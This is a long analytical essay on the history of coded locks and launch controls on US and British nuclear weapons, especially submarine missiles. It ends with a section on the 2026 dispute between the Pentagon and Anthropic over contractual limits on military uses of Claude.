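PBS NewsHour reporters later watched a drill on the USS *Pennsylvania*, which could carry 24 Trident missiles. The drill simulated the launch of three. The weapons officer held the firing key, a black device that looked like a joystick.

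A launch therefore needed at least five people: the captain, the executive officer, the weapons officer and the two members of the team. If different pairs checked the message and held the fire control keys, it needed seven. Most of the other crew members also had jobs during a launch and would have heard about it over the public-address system.

Before 1997, however, everything these people needed to launch the missiles was already on board. In the 1984 memo, the Chief of Naval Operations stated that "under no circumstances" could a captain fire without authorization from the president or a successor. But the critics were asking whether a captain and a few willing officers were able to fire without it, not whether they were allowed to. In response, the Navy pointed to the number of people a launch required and the division of the keys.

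### Talking to a submerged boat

Opponents of locks on submarines often pointed to the difficulty of communicating with the boats. Seawater blocks most radio signals. Very low frequency signals penetrate only about thirty feet, so a boat that stays deeper has to trail a long antenna near the surface, which limits its speed. Extremely low frequency signals reach normal patrol depths but carry almost no information. The Navy used them as a "bell ringer" to tell a boat to come up and listen on another frequency. A three-letter group took about fifteen minutes to arrive, so a launch order of 150 characters would have taken more than twelve hours.

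In January 1988 *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, printed two opposing articles on the subject. A critic argued that the links between the president and the submarines were few, fragile and one-way. The Navy had told government auditors that its fixed very low frequency stations would last only briefly, if at all, in a nuclear war, and it did not expect the extremely low frequency system to survive one either. Orders would then depend on a few TACAMO ("take charge and move out") radio aircraft, which needed runways, fuel, maintenance and rested crews. The fleet was also shrinking, from 41 missile submarines in 1980 to perhaps 20 by 1997, and losing contact with one Trident boat would keep some 192 warheads out of the war.

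The other article was by Rear Admiral W. J. Holland, the retired officer who later credited the Air Force with putting locks on the Minuteman of its own accord. Holland replied that a submarine on alert was in constant contact and began to receive a message before it reached the Minuteman launch centers. He blamed the submarines' reputation for poor communications partly on submariners' own silence. In the Second World War, German submarines had to report by radio every night, and the Allies used those reports to find them. American submariners concluded that they should not transmit or discuss how they received messages.

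Weinstein added that an agency outside the Navy evaluated communications on every patrol and had found contact with boats on alert "virtually unbroken" over two decades. A launch order would go out from airborne command posts, ships and land stations as well as from the two TACAMO aircraft that were always in the air, one over each ocean. But a peacetime record is weak evidence of what communications would remain after an enemy had destroyed the land stations, and the critic had the stronger argument on that point.

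Whichever side was right, the dispute did little to support the case against locks. Wiesner's answer about units in Europe also applied to submarines. The Navy's rules forbade a crew to fire without an order, and the code could be sent with that order.

Holland's other main argument also favors locks. He pointed out that the Air Force needed fast communications because its missiles and bombers might be destroyed within minutes. A submarine that the enemy cannot find can wait, so headquarters can repeat a message until it arrives complete. If each transmission had a 70 percent chance of getting through intact, and the chances were independent, five transmissions would succeed 99.8 percent of the time. The chances would not be fully independent, since a strike that destroyed one transmitter might destroy several, but that strike would stop the order as well as the code.

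The more serious danger was a mistake that affected every boat at once. If a headquarters sent out the wrong code, or if the codes held ashore no longer matched those set at sea, repeating the message would not help. A submarine captain could not send somebody to fetch the right code, and transmitting a question might reveal the boat's position. Good bookkeeping and frequent tests could reduce this risk but not eliminate it, whereas a submarine whose missiles had no locks did not face it at all.

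### Reliability and the Navy's share of the budget

Admiral Gerald Miller's objection, which was about deterrence, appeared in a letter to the *Submarine Review*, the Naval Submarine League's journal. He was replying to three young lieutenants who had criticized a 1961 war game in which officers at Strategic Air Command's headquarters tested whether the Navy's first submarine missile, Polaris, could survive an attack. Miller and the others defending Polaris had worked by hand with maps, adding machines and a book of probability tables. He thought the game should never have taken place, but that the issue behind it was real, because a credible Polaris threatened the budgets for bombers and land-based missiles.

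Miller saw the campaign for locks as a second attack on the submarine force. In 1961 the submarine's rivals had questioned whether it could survive, and now they would question whether its missiles would work. If PALs made Trident considerably less reliable, he argued, it would play a smaller part in deterrence, which would be bad for peace and for "the Navy's role in the events of the future". He openly acknowledged that money was also at stake, because a more successful system contributes more to deterrence and so receives a larger share of the country's spending on deterrence.

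His argument depended on the size of the loss, which he did not estimate. Miller suggested that the lieutenants build a model to estimate it. A lock inside each warhead would add a part that could fail, and a country especially needs its missile submarines to be reliable because they are meant to retaliate after its other forces are gone. But the Navy already planned for failures. Weinstein wrote that war plans assumed a very low probability that a missile would fail and included enough redundancy to make up for it. If the locks had failed in one warhead out of a hundred, the plans would have needed slightly more redundancy. Because a single boat carried 192 warheads, that failure rate would hardly have persuaded the Soviet Union that an attack was safe.

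Too little control can also weaken deterrence. A Soviet leader in a crisis had to consider whether an American captain who had lost contact might fire without orders. The critic in *Proceedings* noted that losing the extremely low frequency signal could be a sign that an attack on the United States had begun. A boat that lost the signal was only supposed to come up and listen on its other receivers, but if the crew heard nothing there, it would have had to decide what the silence meant. A lock would have prevented a launch if the crew wrongly decided to fire.

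### Safety in numbers

Navy officers considered a lock unnecessary because neither one person nor a small group could launch a missile. Around 1999, Holland wrote in his letter to the Naval Submarine League's journal that people who think mechanical interlocks are better than human ones had never accepted this argument. He noted that the most eloquent academic critics had gained their practical experience in the Air Force, a description that fits Bruce Blair.

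Holland was right that a submarine launch took more people than a Minuteman launch. Neither the captain nor the weapons officer could have fired a missile without the other's key, so the Navy's system protected against one disturbed person about as well as a lock would have.

How well it worked against a group depends on whether the members decide independently. Suppose that in a crisis each of the five has a 1 in 100 chance of being willing to join an unauthorized launch. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five agree is 1 in 10 billion. If instead the captain decides first, with the same 1 in 100 chance, and each of the other four then has an even chance of going along, the chance is 1 in 1,600. These invented numbers illustrate that the protection comes much more from independent decisions than from the number of people.

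The five people on a submarine could not easily be independent of one another, because they lived together for weeks, received the same news, and worked for the same captain, who wrote the reports on which their careers depended. Only four of those who took part in a launch had to check the message itself. The rest would have had to rely on what those four told them, and an order to prepare the missiles would have seemed familiar because crews practiced launches often. Nobody outside a submerged boat could veto its launch, whereas Minuteman crews in separate launch centers could veto one another's.

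No evidence suggests that an American submarine crew ever tried to launch a missile without authority, and it is difficult to imagine what would persuade four experienced officers and sailors to do so in peacetime. An honest mistake in wartime is more plausible. Officers who have trained for years to retaliate, and who believe that their country has been destroyed, might convince each other that a doubtful message was good enough. The Navy's procedures guarded much less well against a group sincerely trying to do its duty than against one deranged person.

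### Special trust and confidence

Miller complained that the people who wanted locks did not understand the term "special trust and confidence", which comes from the commission that the president grants to each American officer. In his view, these critics invented stories in which a Trident captain blows up the world, alone or with the crew's help, and some questioned the sanity of anyone who would serve with such weapons. But he accepted that their concern about a war started by mistake or design was genuine, and he considered their objections among the more sensible ones that Trident faced.

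This argument reflects a practical concern as well as hurt pride. Warships have long operated out of reach of their governments, so navies choose captains carefully and rely on their judgment. Locks may weaken this system if people come to depend on them. Holland worried that they "downplay the importance" of selecting and training people well and following good procedures. Strategic Air Command's actions in 1977 lend his concern some support. It installed a working code on the Minuteman and immediately allowed one of the two officers on duty to sleep.

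But the Navy did check the people it trusted with its missiles. It screened everyone involved in its nuclear weapons program and continued to monitor them. It denied the captain the firing key and required a second officer to agree to a launch. Each of these rules guarded against a trusted officer going wrong, and captains did not treat them as insults. A code held outside the boat extends the same precaution to the officers as a group. Someone who accepts that the captain needs the executive officer's agreement has already accepted the principle. They can still reasonably argue that a group of officers is so much safer than a single one that a further check isn't worthwhile, but that is a judgment about probabilities rather than honor.

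The two kinds of safeguard also fail for different reasons. Selection and training protect against unfit people and help a good officer refuse an illegal order, which a lock can't do. A lock protects against fit people who are misinformed. So Holland had good reason to invest in people, but not to make them the only barrier.

### "Who Needs PALs?"

In February 1986 Harvard's Kennedy School of Government held a conference on controls for naval nuclear weapons. Miller read a draft of the minutes and concluded that an "organized effort" was under way to put PALs on every missile in the Navy and give civilians control of them. In July 1988 he made his case to a wider naval audience in "Who Needs PALs?", an article in *Proceedings*. Replies ran in the September, October and November issues. Feaver and Peter Stein, who had published their study of the locks the year before, wrote the October reply.

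Another retired rear admiral, Eugene Carroll, wrote the November reply, which shows how bitter the debate had become. Carroll was deputy director of the Center for Defense Information, a research group critical of Pentagon policy. His entire letter in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine was about one of Miller's footnotes, which cited a report that the FBI had "directly linked" the center with Soviet disinformation. According to Carroll, the FBI document ran to 12,000 words and mentioned the center only twice. One passage noted that the center had no official tie to a European group of retired generals who favored disarmament. The other recorded personal contacts between the center's Admiral Gene La Rocque and a Soviet general. Carroll added that the Reverend Sun Myung Moon's organization funded the group behind Miller's source.

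Holland was suspicious of some of the people who warned about unauthorized launches at sea. He wrote that advocates of land-based missiles had first raised the danger in the late 1970s, and that academics took it up later. He also predicted that some critics would keep demanding new restrictions whatever the Navy installed, because "their real aim is nuclear disarmament". He called disarmament a laudable goal, but a political one that people ought to pursue openly.

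This suspicion had some basis, because a person who wants the missiles scrapped loses nothing if a lock makes them less reliable, and so may underestimate that drawback. But the same reasoning applies to an admiral who has said that his service's budget depends on the missiles' reputation. Both sides' motives are reasons to check their estimates, but they aren't evidence of how likely a crew is to fire by mistake.

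The history of the locks also counts against Holland's argument. People who favored disarmament joined the campaign in the 1980s, but the idea had come from RAND, which planned for nuclear war, and from the laboratories that built the weapons.

### Carriers and surface ships

The Navy treated its bombs and shorter-range missiles differently from its submarine missiles. The program that Kennedy chose in 1962 included attack aircraft on carriers in European waters. Yet even in the 1980s the Navy generally did not use PALs at sea, and used them only when it brought certain weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, ashore. The Navy had some support in Congress from the beginning because Holifield had doubts about locks on American ships.

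The question of locks on the Navy's tactical nuclear weapons disappeared when the weapons were withdrawn. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered them off ships and attack submarines. In 1994 a Pentagon review ended the option of returning nuclear bombs to carriers or nuclear cruise missiles to surface ships, but kept the ability to return the cruise missiles to submarines. The Naval Submarine League's journal reported the change alongside a 22 percent cut in the planned number of missile submarines. By then, the Navy's most important remaining decision about locks was, by far, whether to put them on its missile submarines.

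### The 1992 commission

Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense under Bush, set up the Federal Advisory Committee on Nuclear Fail-Safe and Risk Reduction to review how well the United States controlled its nuclear weapons. The government has released the committee's 1992 final report, but with large parts removed. NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, describes the released parts in its *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026).

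Jeane Kirkpatrick, President Ronald Reagan's former ambassador to the United Nations, chaired the committee and is the only member NTI names. Three working groups covered security, technology and risk reduction. Five study groups looked in more detail at policy, weapon systems, the command and control system, ways to destroy a missile after launch, and devices for positive control. To keep the work independent, the committee heard from experts outside government, had teams attack its conclusions, and took account of dissenting views.

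Cheney asked the committee to judge how well the system dealt with the always/never problem. He also asked whether it was desirable and feasible to put coded control devices on nuclear weapons at sea, and to fit all nuclear weapons with devices that could destroy them after launch.

A code stops a crew from launching without permission, but it does nothing once somebody has sent a valid code by mistake. A destruct device could still stop the missile in flight, but an enemy might learn the destruct signal and use it to destroy an entire retaliatory strike. For the armed forces, that prospect is much worse than a lock that sometimes fails to open. The study group compared five versions, one of which would have involved both the United States and Russia. Little is publicly known about what the committee advised on destruct devices or what became of the advice.

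The technology group considered electronic locks with cryptographic codes for every nuclear weapon system at sea, and the committee recommended a control on submarine missiles that would make a launch depend on a message from outside the boat. In September 1994 the recommendation became part of a policy for all the services. The Department of Defense's *DOD Review Recommends Reduction in Nuclear Force* (1994) announced that every American nuclear weapon system, "including submarines", should have a coded control device by 1997. The review also called for better coded locks on the Minuteman III and the B-52 bomber.

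### A combination sent with the order

The Navy has not published the design, but a description of launch orders from soon afterward gives a good idea of how it works. *Communicating with SSBNs* (Lewis 2006) summarizes this description from *Big Red*, Douglas Waller's book about life on a Trident submarine. An order contains the war plan to carry out, the date and time window for the attack, an authentication code, and the combination to the safe that holds the launch keys.

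The crew still checks the message and works through the same procedure, but until the order arrives, nobody aboard knows the combination to the safe that holds the keys. As on the Minuteman after 1977, the control restrains the crew but not the commanders who hold the code.

The safe is a use control on the boat's launch system, and there is no sign that the Navy added a PAL to the warheads. It gives less protection than a lock inside a weapon would, because sailors on a long patrol have tools and time, and a determined group might eventually force the safe or find a way around the keys. But they would have to do so in front of shipmates who would know that no valid order had come, because a valid order would have opened the safe. The shipmates' knowledge may protect the weapons as much as the safe's strength does. Before 1997, a sailor outside the small group that checked the message had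 no simple way to tell a real order from a false one.

### Why the Navy accepted it

Better communications are the least convincing explanation for why the Navy later accepted a lock. The Navy built the extremely low frequency system and was replacing its TACAMO aircraft with a newer model, and in the late 1980s it expected a new satellite network in the early 1990s. These changes made it more certain that a code would arrive. But Navy officers had insisted all along that communications were excellent, and an article in the Naval Submarine League's journal after the 1991 Gulf War still called them "very robust". If those officers were right, communications had not been a good reason to refuse a lock in 1988, and improving them cannot explain the later change.

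The end of the Cold War mattered more. The committee judged that the threat of a massive surprise attack had virtually disappeared, so a small loss of reliability would be less serious than in 1985. Bombers no longer stood on daily alert, and the fleet was shrinking. But crews were also less likely to face a crisis in which they might fire by mistake. The end of the Cold War therefore reduced both the drawbacks of the lock and the need for it, and by itself would have been just as good a reason to leave the submarines alone. The timing does not fit perfectly either, because the committee was already at work in November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union dissolved.

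The design removed most of Miller's objection. A safe does not touch the missile or the warhead, so it cannot make either less reliable. If it jams after a valid order has arrived, the crew can try to force it open, whereas nobody at sea can repair a warhead that has disabled itself. Fitting safes was also a much smaller job than putting locks inside the weapons. The Department of Defense's annual report for 1995 listed 15 Ohio-class boats in service and three more due by August 1997, so controls on each boat required at most 18 installations. At 192 warheads a boat, locks inside the weapons would have required nearly 3,500. Combination safes were not new, and the Navy could have proposed one in 1970, so the design helps explain why the Navy accepted the decision but not why the decision came when it did.

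The outside review is the remaining explanation, and it fits the dates best. Submarine missiles had gone decades without a binding code when a committee recommended one in 1992. The Pentagon adopted the policy in 1994, and the Navy had carried it out by 1997. The committee's makeup answered the charge that supporters of locks really wanted disarmament, since nobody could plausibly say that of Cheney or of Kirkpatrick, a prominent anticommunist. The 1994 policy also applied to every service, which made it harder to read as an attack by the Air Force on the Navy's budget. Much of the committee's report is still secret, so it is impossible to tell whether senior naval officers fought the recommendation, bargained over its design or quietly helped to write it.

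It is also uncertain how many of the officers who had opposed the controls changed their minds. Holland's letter of around 1999, written after the new controls were in place, repeats the case he and others had made in the 1980s that a launch took too many people for unauthorized launch to be a real danger, and that the devices were costly. The Navy had obeyed a secretary of defense who was entitled to decide the matter, but some of its retired officers still thought the decision was wrong.

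## Britain's choice to do without coded locks

The Royal Navy has carried American-built Trident missiles since 1994, but it has not adopted the kind of control that the US Navy finished fitting in 1997. Each British submarine sails with everything its crew needs to launch its missiles. The Royal Air Force's British-made bombs had no coded locks either. However, British forces also handled American nuclear weapons for decades, and some of those did have locks.

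### American weapons in British hands

In 1958 the United States began supplying Britain with nuclear bombs under Project E, because Britain had too few of its own to arm its bombers. Cheng reports in *Britain's Nuclear Command, Control and Operations* that 72 Valiant bombers carried these bombs, and that strict American custody limited how widely the RAF could disperse its force. British crews also manned sixty Thor missiles, while American officers controlled the warheads. The Thors never received PALs, probably because they left service in 1963, before Kennedy's program was due to finish.

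In return, the prime minister had a say in the use of American forces. Under the US and UK governments' *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958), the two leaders would "speak personally with each other" before committing the Thors or the American bombers based in Britain to an attack. The United States physically controlled the Thor warheads, but Britain's veto over the American bombers depended on the two leaders having that conversation.

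In April 1980 the defence secretary, Francis Pym, told a member of Parliament that using British nuclear weapons on naval helicopters required only the British government's authority, while using American ones on the RAF's Nimrod patrol aircraft required both governments' authority (Hansard, 1980). Lobster's *British deployment of nuclear weapons* lists the British Army's nuclear artillery shells and Lance missile warheads in Germany as American-controlled too.

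| Weapon | British users | Whose warhead | Who had to authorize use | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project E bombs | RAF bombers, 1958 to 1969 | American | Both governments | American custody |
| Thor missiles | RAF, 1958 to 1963 | American | Both governments | American custody and dual key, no PALs |
| Depth bombs | RAF Nimrods | American | Both governments | American custody |
| Lance missiles and artillery shells | British Army in Germany | American | Both governments | American custody, with PALs on Lance and newer shells |
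| WE 177 bombs | RAF and Royal Navy | British | British government | A key, no code |
| Polaris and Trident missiles | Royal Navy | British | Prime minister | Procedures aboard, no code from outside |

RAF pilots did not need a code to use British nuclear bombs, although British gunners needed an American code to use Lance missiles.

British ministers worried about who might order their forces to fire. According to Thin Pinstriped Line's *The bomber will always get through* (2024), the defence minister wrote to NATO's supreme commanders in Europe and the Atlantic in 1962, asking them not to order British commanders to use nuclear weapons until they were sure that London agreed. He asked for a promise, although a code held in London would have guaranteed this, at least for British bombs.

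### A key for the bombs

The RAF received its first WE 177 in 1966, and the weapon became Britain's main tactical nuclear bomb. Walker (2019), in *A History of the United Kingdom’s WE 177 Nuclear Weapons Programme*, puts the stockpile at 270 by 1977.

On 15 November 2007 the BBC program *Newsnight* reported that the RAF had armed its nuclear bombs by turning a bicycle lock key, until it withdrew the last of them in 1998. In a summary of the broadcast the next day, *British nukes were protected by bike locks*, the science writer P. D. Smith (2007) concluded that nothing would have stopped terrorists from detonating a stolen bomb. That may overstate the danger, because arming a bomb is only one step toward setting it off. But WSWS (2007), a socialist news site, also took the program to mean that the bomb itself had no other security.

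The defence ministry declined to answer questions about the BBC's findings, according to AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007).

The American scheme separates authorization, environment and intent, and turning a key shows only the crew's intent. Authorization for a British bomb came through orders and procedures, and guards had to keep everyone else away. Pym had assured Parliament in 1980 that "most stringent measures" prevented use without approval at the highest level, but he would not describe them.

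Cost does not explain the missing lock very well. Walker recounts that in 1962 ministers argued over whether to spend £13.5 million on a high-yield version of the bomb. Garwin remembered an American lock costing about $20,000, so locks for 270 bombs would have cost $5.4 million, or roughly £1.9 million at the exchange rate of the time. Fitting an American device into a British bomb would have added to the cost, but probably not enough to make it the deciding factor.

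### Zuckerman and the Royal Navy

*Newsnight* also found papers from a 1966 dispute, two years before the first British missile submarine went on patrol. Solly Zuckerman, the chief scientific adviser, told the defence secretary, Denis Healey, that the government would need to be certain its weapons were under "some form of 'ironclad' control". The Navy replied that it would be "invidious" to suggest that its officers "may, in difficult circumstances, act in defiance of their clear orders". Smith writes that the Navy blocked the safeguards.

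Zuckerman had already clashed with the RAF. In 1962 he argued that any warhead above ten kilotons was unsuitable for tactical use, while the air staff wanted 300 kilotons. The services may therefore have read his advice on control as another attempt to restrict them.

These accounts give only fragments of the 1966 exchange. "Ironclad" control could mean a coded lock, as *Newsnight* interpreted it, or stricter procedures. The Ministry of Defence still keeps The National Archives' *Sir Solly Zuckerman's file on nuclear weapons* closed. The file covers 1960 to 1964 and is not due for reconsideration until 2030. It ends too early to include the dispute, but it might show what Zuckerman thought of Kennedy's decision.

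The Navy's answer resembles the American admirals' appeal to "special trust and confidence", but it addresses only officers who might defy "clear orders". An officer who has lost contact with London, or who has half of a garbled message, has no clear order to defy and could fire wrongly while trying to obey.

By 2007 the ministry was giving a different reason, telling the BBC that safeguards like PALs were "not relevant" to Trident because a launch needs a coordinated effort by key people in a crew of 150. The US Navy had made much the same argument in the 1980s but later fitted a control.

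### From the prime minister to the boat

The fullest public description of the British system is *United Kingdom* (2019) by John Gower, a retired rear admiral who commanded two submarines and later worked on nuclear policy at the ministry. Gower limits himself to what the government has already made public.

Only the prime minister can order a launch. Officials and a small group of ministers advise, and the armed forces' only formal role in the decision is to say whether an option is feasible. The prime minister picks a set of targets. The firing message identifies that set by a designator that the submarine's weapon system recognizes, and gives the date and time of launch and any special limits.

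The prime minister authenticates the message at one of several secure sites, the main one a bunker under the Ministry of Defence. Two operators encode it with separate sets of cryptographic material, and two authorized people handle it at every later stage. It goes out by several radio routes, at least one of which should survive a devastating attack on Britain.

Aboard the submarine, two officers other than the captain check that the message is genuine and decode it with their own matching sets of codes. The crew then targets the missiles and moves the submarine to a launch position. The captain must also turn a key to permit firing. Nobody can recall or destroy a missile after launch, so officials would advise a doubtful prime minister to wait until the last safe moment before sending the order.

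SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, also describes a British "two-man rule", under which the prime minister and a senior deputy both take part in sending the order. In Gower's account, the prime minister alone makes the decision. The two descriptions are compatible if the deputy only confirms the order.

None of these checks physically prevents a launch without an order. Gower writes that the system has no physical or electronic PALs because of Britain's policy of "last resort".

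### The letters of last resort

Each new prime minister prepares a sealed letter for the captain of each of the four submarines. It tells the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government and the means of sending orders. Only the prime minister knows what it says. A captain who suspects such an attack must complete a long series of checks before opening the letter.

Pashby (2026), in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*, repeats four options that the *Guardian* reported in 2016. The prime minister might tell the captain to retaliate, go to Australia, join the Americans if they still exist, or "use your own judgment". The last would be a very pure form of advance authority, because one naval officer would decide whether to fire on behalf of a government that no longer existed.

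Gower argues that the letters deter regardless of their contents, because an enemy who destroyed London could not rule out that the prime minister had ordered retaliation. This works only if the enemy believes that a submarine can fire without hearing from London. The government did not formally acknowledge the arrangement until 2008, so for forty years it deterred mainly enemies who had guessed that it existed.

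Gower says the last resort has been part of the system since Britain first adopted submarine missiles. Robert Forsyth, who served as second in command of a Polaris submarine and left the Navy in 1981, commented on Gower's essay that the letters came later. If Forsyth is right, they cannot be the original reason for doing without locks. The surviving quotation from 1966 is also about officers' honor, not a destroyed government.

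### One boat at sea

Whatever Britain's original motive for doing without locks, the letter of last resort is a stronger argument against them than any the US Navy offered. Wiesner's answer that a code could be sent with the order does not help here, because a British submarine may already have its order in a safe on board. If the code were kept only ashore, the attack that made the crew turn to the letter would also cut them off from the code they needed to carry out an order to fire.

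Britain's small size makes this worse. The United States can spread codes among headquarters across a continent, but one heavy attack could reach every headquarters in Britain and kill the people who would send the code. The prime minister can nominate deputies in a crisis, though they might die too. The time needed to enter a code matters much less, because the Navy has kept its missiles untargeted since 1994 and normally at several days' notice to fire.

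The small size of Britain's force also weakens the case for locks. Britain usually has one missile submarine on patrol. Suppose a lock has a 2 percent chance of keeping a boat from firing after a valid order. A country with ten boats at sea would be unable to fire 2 percent of its missiles on average, and if the failures were independent, it would practically never be unable to fire any. Britain would have a 2 percent chance of losing the use of its whole retaliatory force. Britain also has only one crew at sea that might fire without authority, so if all crews are equally reliable, a lock would prevent a tenth as many unauthorized launches for Britain as for the country with ten boats.

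### What the captain has to judge

The case against the British choice starts from the problem that a submarine captain who hears nothing from home has to work out whether Britain has been destroyed or the radio is broken. Suppose the chance of a long silence in a given year is 1 in 1,000 from a fault and 1 in 10,000 from the destruction of Britain. A silence is then ten times as likely to come from a fault. If three further checks all point to destruction, and each would do so only one time in ten if the cause were a fault, the odds become 100 to 1 that Britain has been destroyed.

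That calculation assumes the checks are independent, which they may not be on a submarine. Forsyth recalls that listening for the BBC was one way to find out whether Britain was under attack. But a damaged antenna could cut off both the BBC and the Navy's own broadcasts at once.

The equipment ashore can fail too. Campbell (2026), in *Key UK Nuclear Deterrent Link Destroyed Over Yorkshire*, reports that part of the relay system for Trident was destroyed in mid-air, and that the ministry would not clarify whether weather or sabotage was responsible. Gower had written that the network had never failed to deliver a test firing message in more than fifty years. The loss of one link does not disprove this, because the network has several. Fragile links give opponents of coded locks a reason not to depend on a code from outside, but they also give supporters an argument, because they make a misleading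 silence more likely.

During his service, Forsyth and his captain agreed that if a firing order arrived while the BBC was still broadcasting *The Archers*, a long-running radio serial, they would not fire at once and might break radio silence to call home. Gower called this insubordination and said it had left a "gaping hole" in British and NATO security. Forsyth answered that they had been fully prepared to fire in retaliation for an attack, as their briefing described.

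By Gower's standard, two trusted officers had planned to depart from a clear order, although the Navy had thought it invidious to suggest that officers might do so. They planned not to fire, which a lock could not have prevented. Their precaution might have caught a false order or a mistake in London, but it could equally have stopped a lawful launch, and nobody ashore would have known beforehand.

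The two men also disagree about the law. Forsyth argues that a captain remains responsible under the Nuremberg principles for an unlawful attack, and so has to judge an order without the information he needs. Gower replies that the captain is not liable because he does not know the targets, and that successive attorneys general have been satisfied with the arrangement. Their dispute exposes an awkward feature of the system, which requires a captain who will not question an order from London but can decide alone, if communications from London stop, that the country has ceased to exist.

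Britain could reduce this reliance on the captain without giving up the letters. It could keep the launch keys in a safe, as the Americans do, and send the combination with any firing order. A second copy inside the prime minister's letter would let the crew open the safe if nobody ashore were left to send the combination. A crew deceived by a false message would then be unable to get the keys. A captain determined to misuse the missiles could still take the combination from the letter, and the safe would add another possible failure on the only boat at sea.

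### Britain in 2026

There is no public sign that Britain has moved toward such a control. After Britain and France agreed in July 2025 to coordinate their nuclear forces more closely, a defence minister told Parliament that only the prime minister could authorize the use of British weapons, according to UK Defence Journal's *Only PM controls UK nuclear weapons says minister*. When Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer in July 2026, Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026) described writing the four letters as a task every new prime minister still faces. That month the defence ministry said it had no documents on the options. In August the Cabinet Office admitted that it had such information but refused to release it, Pashby (2026) reports in *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds about PM’s nuke orders*.

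The larger change came in June 2025, when the government announced that the RAF would fly F-35A fighters able to carry American B61-12 bombs. Jinks explains in *Resolution Tempered With Restraint* that these bombs stay in American custody until the US president releases them. Earlier B61s had PALs, so RAF pilots will probably again train to carry a weapon they cannot arm without an American code.

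## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military AI

In February 2026 the US government moved to cut off Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Presidents, their advisers and outside reviewers had been the main advocates of locks on American nuclear weapons, but in this dispute a supplier wanted the controls and the president sided with the Pentagon against it.

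### What Anthropic wanted to limit

Claude is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from huge amounts of text. It can answer questions and, when connected to other software, carry out tasks without further instructions. American defense and intelligence agencies have used it since 2024, and the Pentagon began using a version called Claude Gov in March 2025.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic trains Claude to follow certain values and requires users to accept a usage policy. Its safeguards on the commercial model detect harmful activity and sometimes stop it, but on Claude Gov they can only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

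The usage policy that applied to the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited the two uses now in dispute. Those prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. The limits were therefore more like the promise that Britain's defence minister sought from NATO's commanders in 1962 than like a PAL.

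For two years the Pentagon did not treat these terms as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

### The ultimatum

In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

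In a strategy issued on 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. *When the Court Said Orwellian* quotes the strategy as calling for models "free from usage policy constraints" and says it ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite follow human intentions.

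Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defense work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were inconsistent, since they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and essential to the military.

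Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized that wider ban.

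Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March, the same day Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote that "we are very close here". They did not reach a deal, and that week the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon mainly objected to a company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Voters can replace the Congress that makes the law and the president who commands the forces, but not Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that operational control belongs to the commander in chief and the department. Thayer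 (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier taking on critical military work while keeping control over lawful uses, because the forces that depend on it cannot be sure what it will allow.

This uncertainty is a version of the "always" half of the always/never problem. Michael told the California court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Suppose a ship's crew has two minutes to stop a swarm of drones and its lawyers are unsure whether the planned defense counts as lethal autonomous warfare. Calling Anthropic would be worse than waiting for a code from headquarters, because the person who answers would be outside the chain of command and know nothing about the battle. Lin found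 no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policy. The company may have meant the call as a concession, since the alternative was to allow no exceptions, but a commander could reasonably dislike either arrangement.

These doubts had grown after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode made officials wonder whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the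 operation.

The Pentagon also argued that canceling its own contracts alone would not solve the problem, because its contractors had built Claude into the products and services they sold it.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic defended its limit on autonomous weapons mainly by pointing to Claude's limitations. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He said this judgment came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, and that Anthropic was not questioning the department's expertise in running operations. An engine maker can set a maximum temperature without claiming authority over the air force, and the maker of a language model may similarly know about failures that a buyer would discover only in use.

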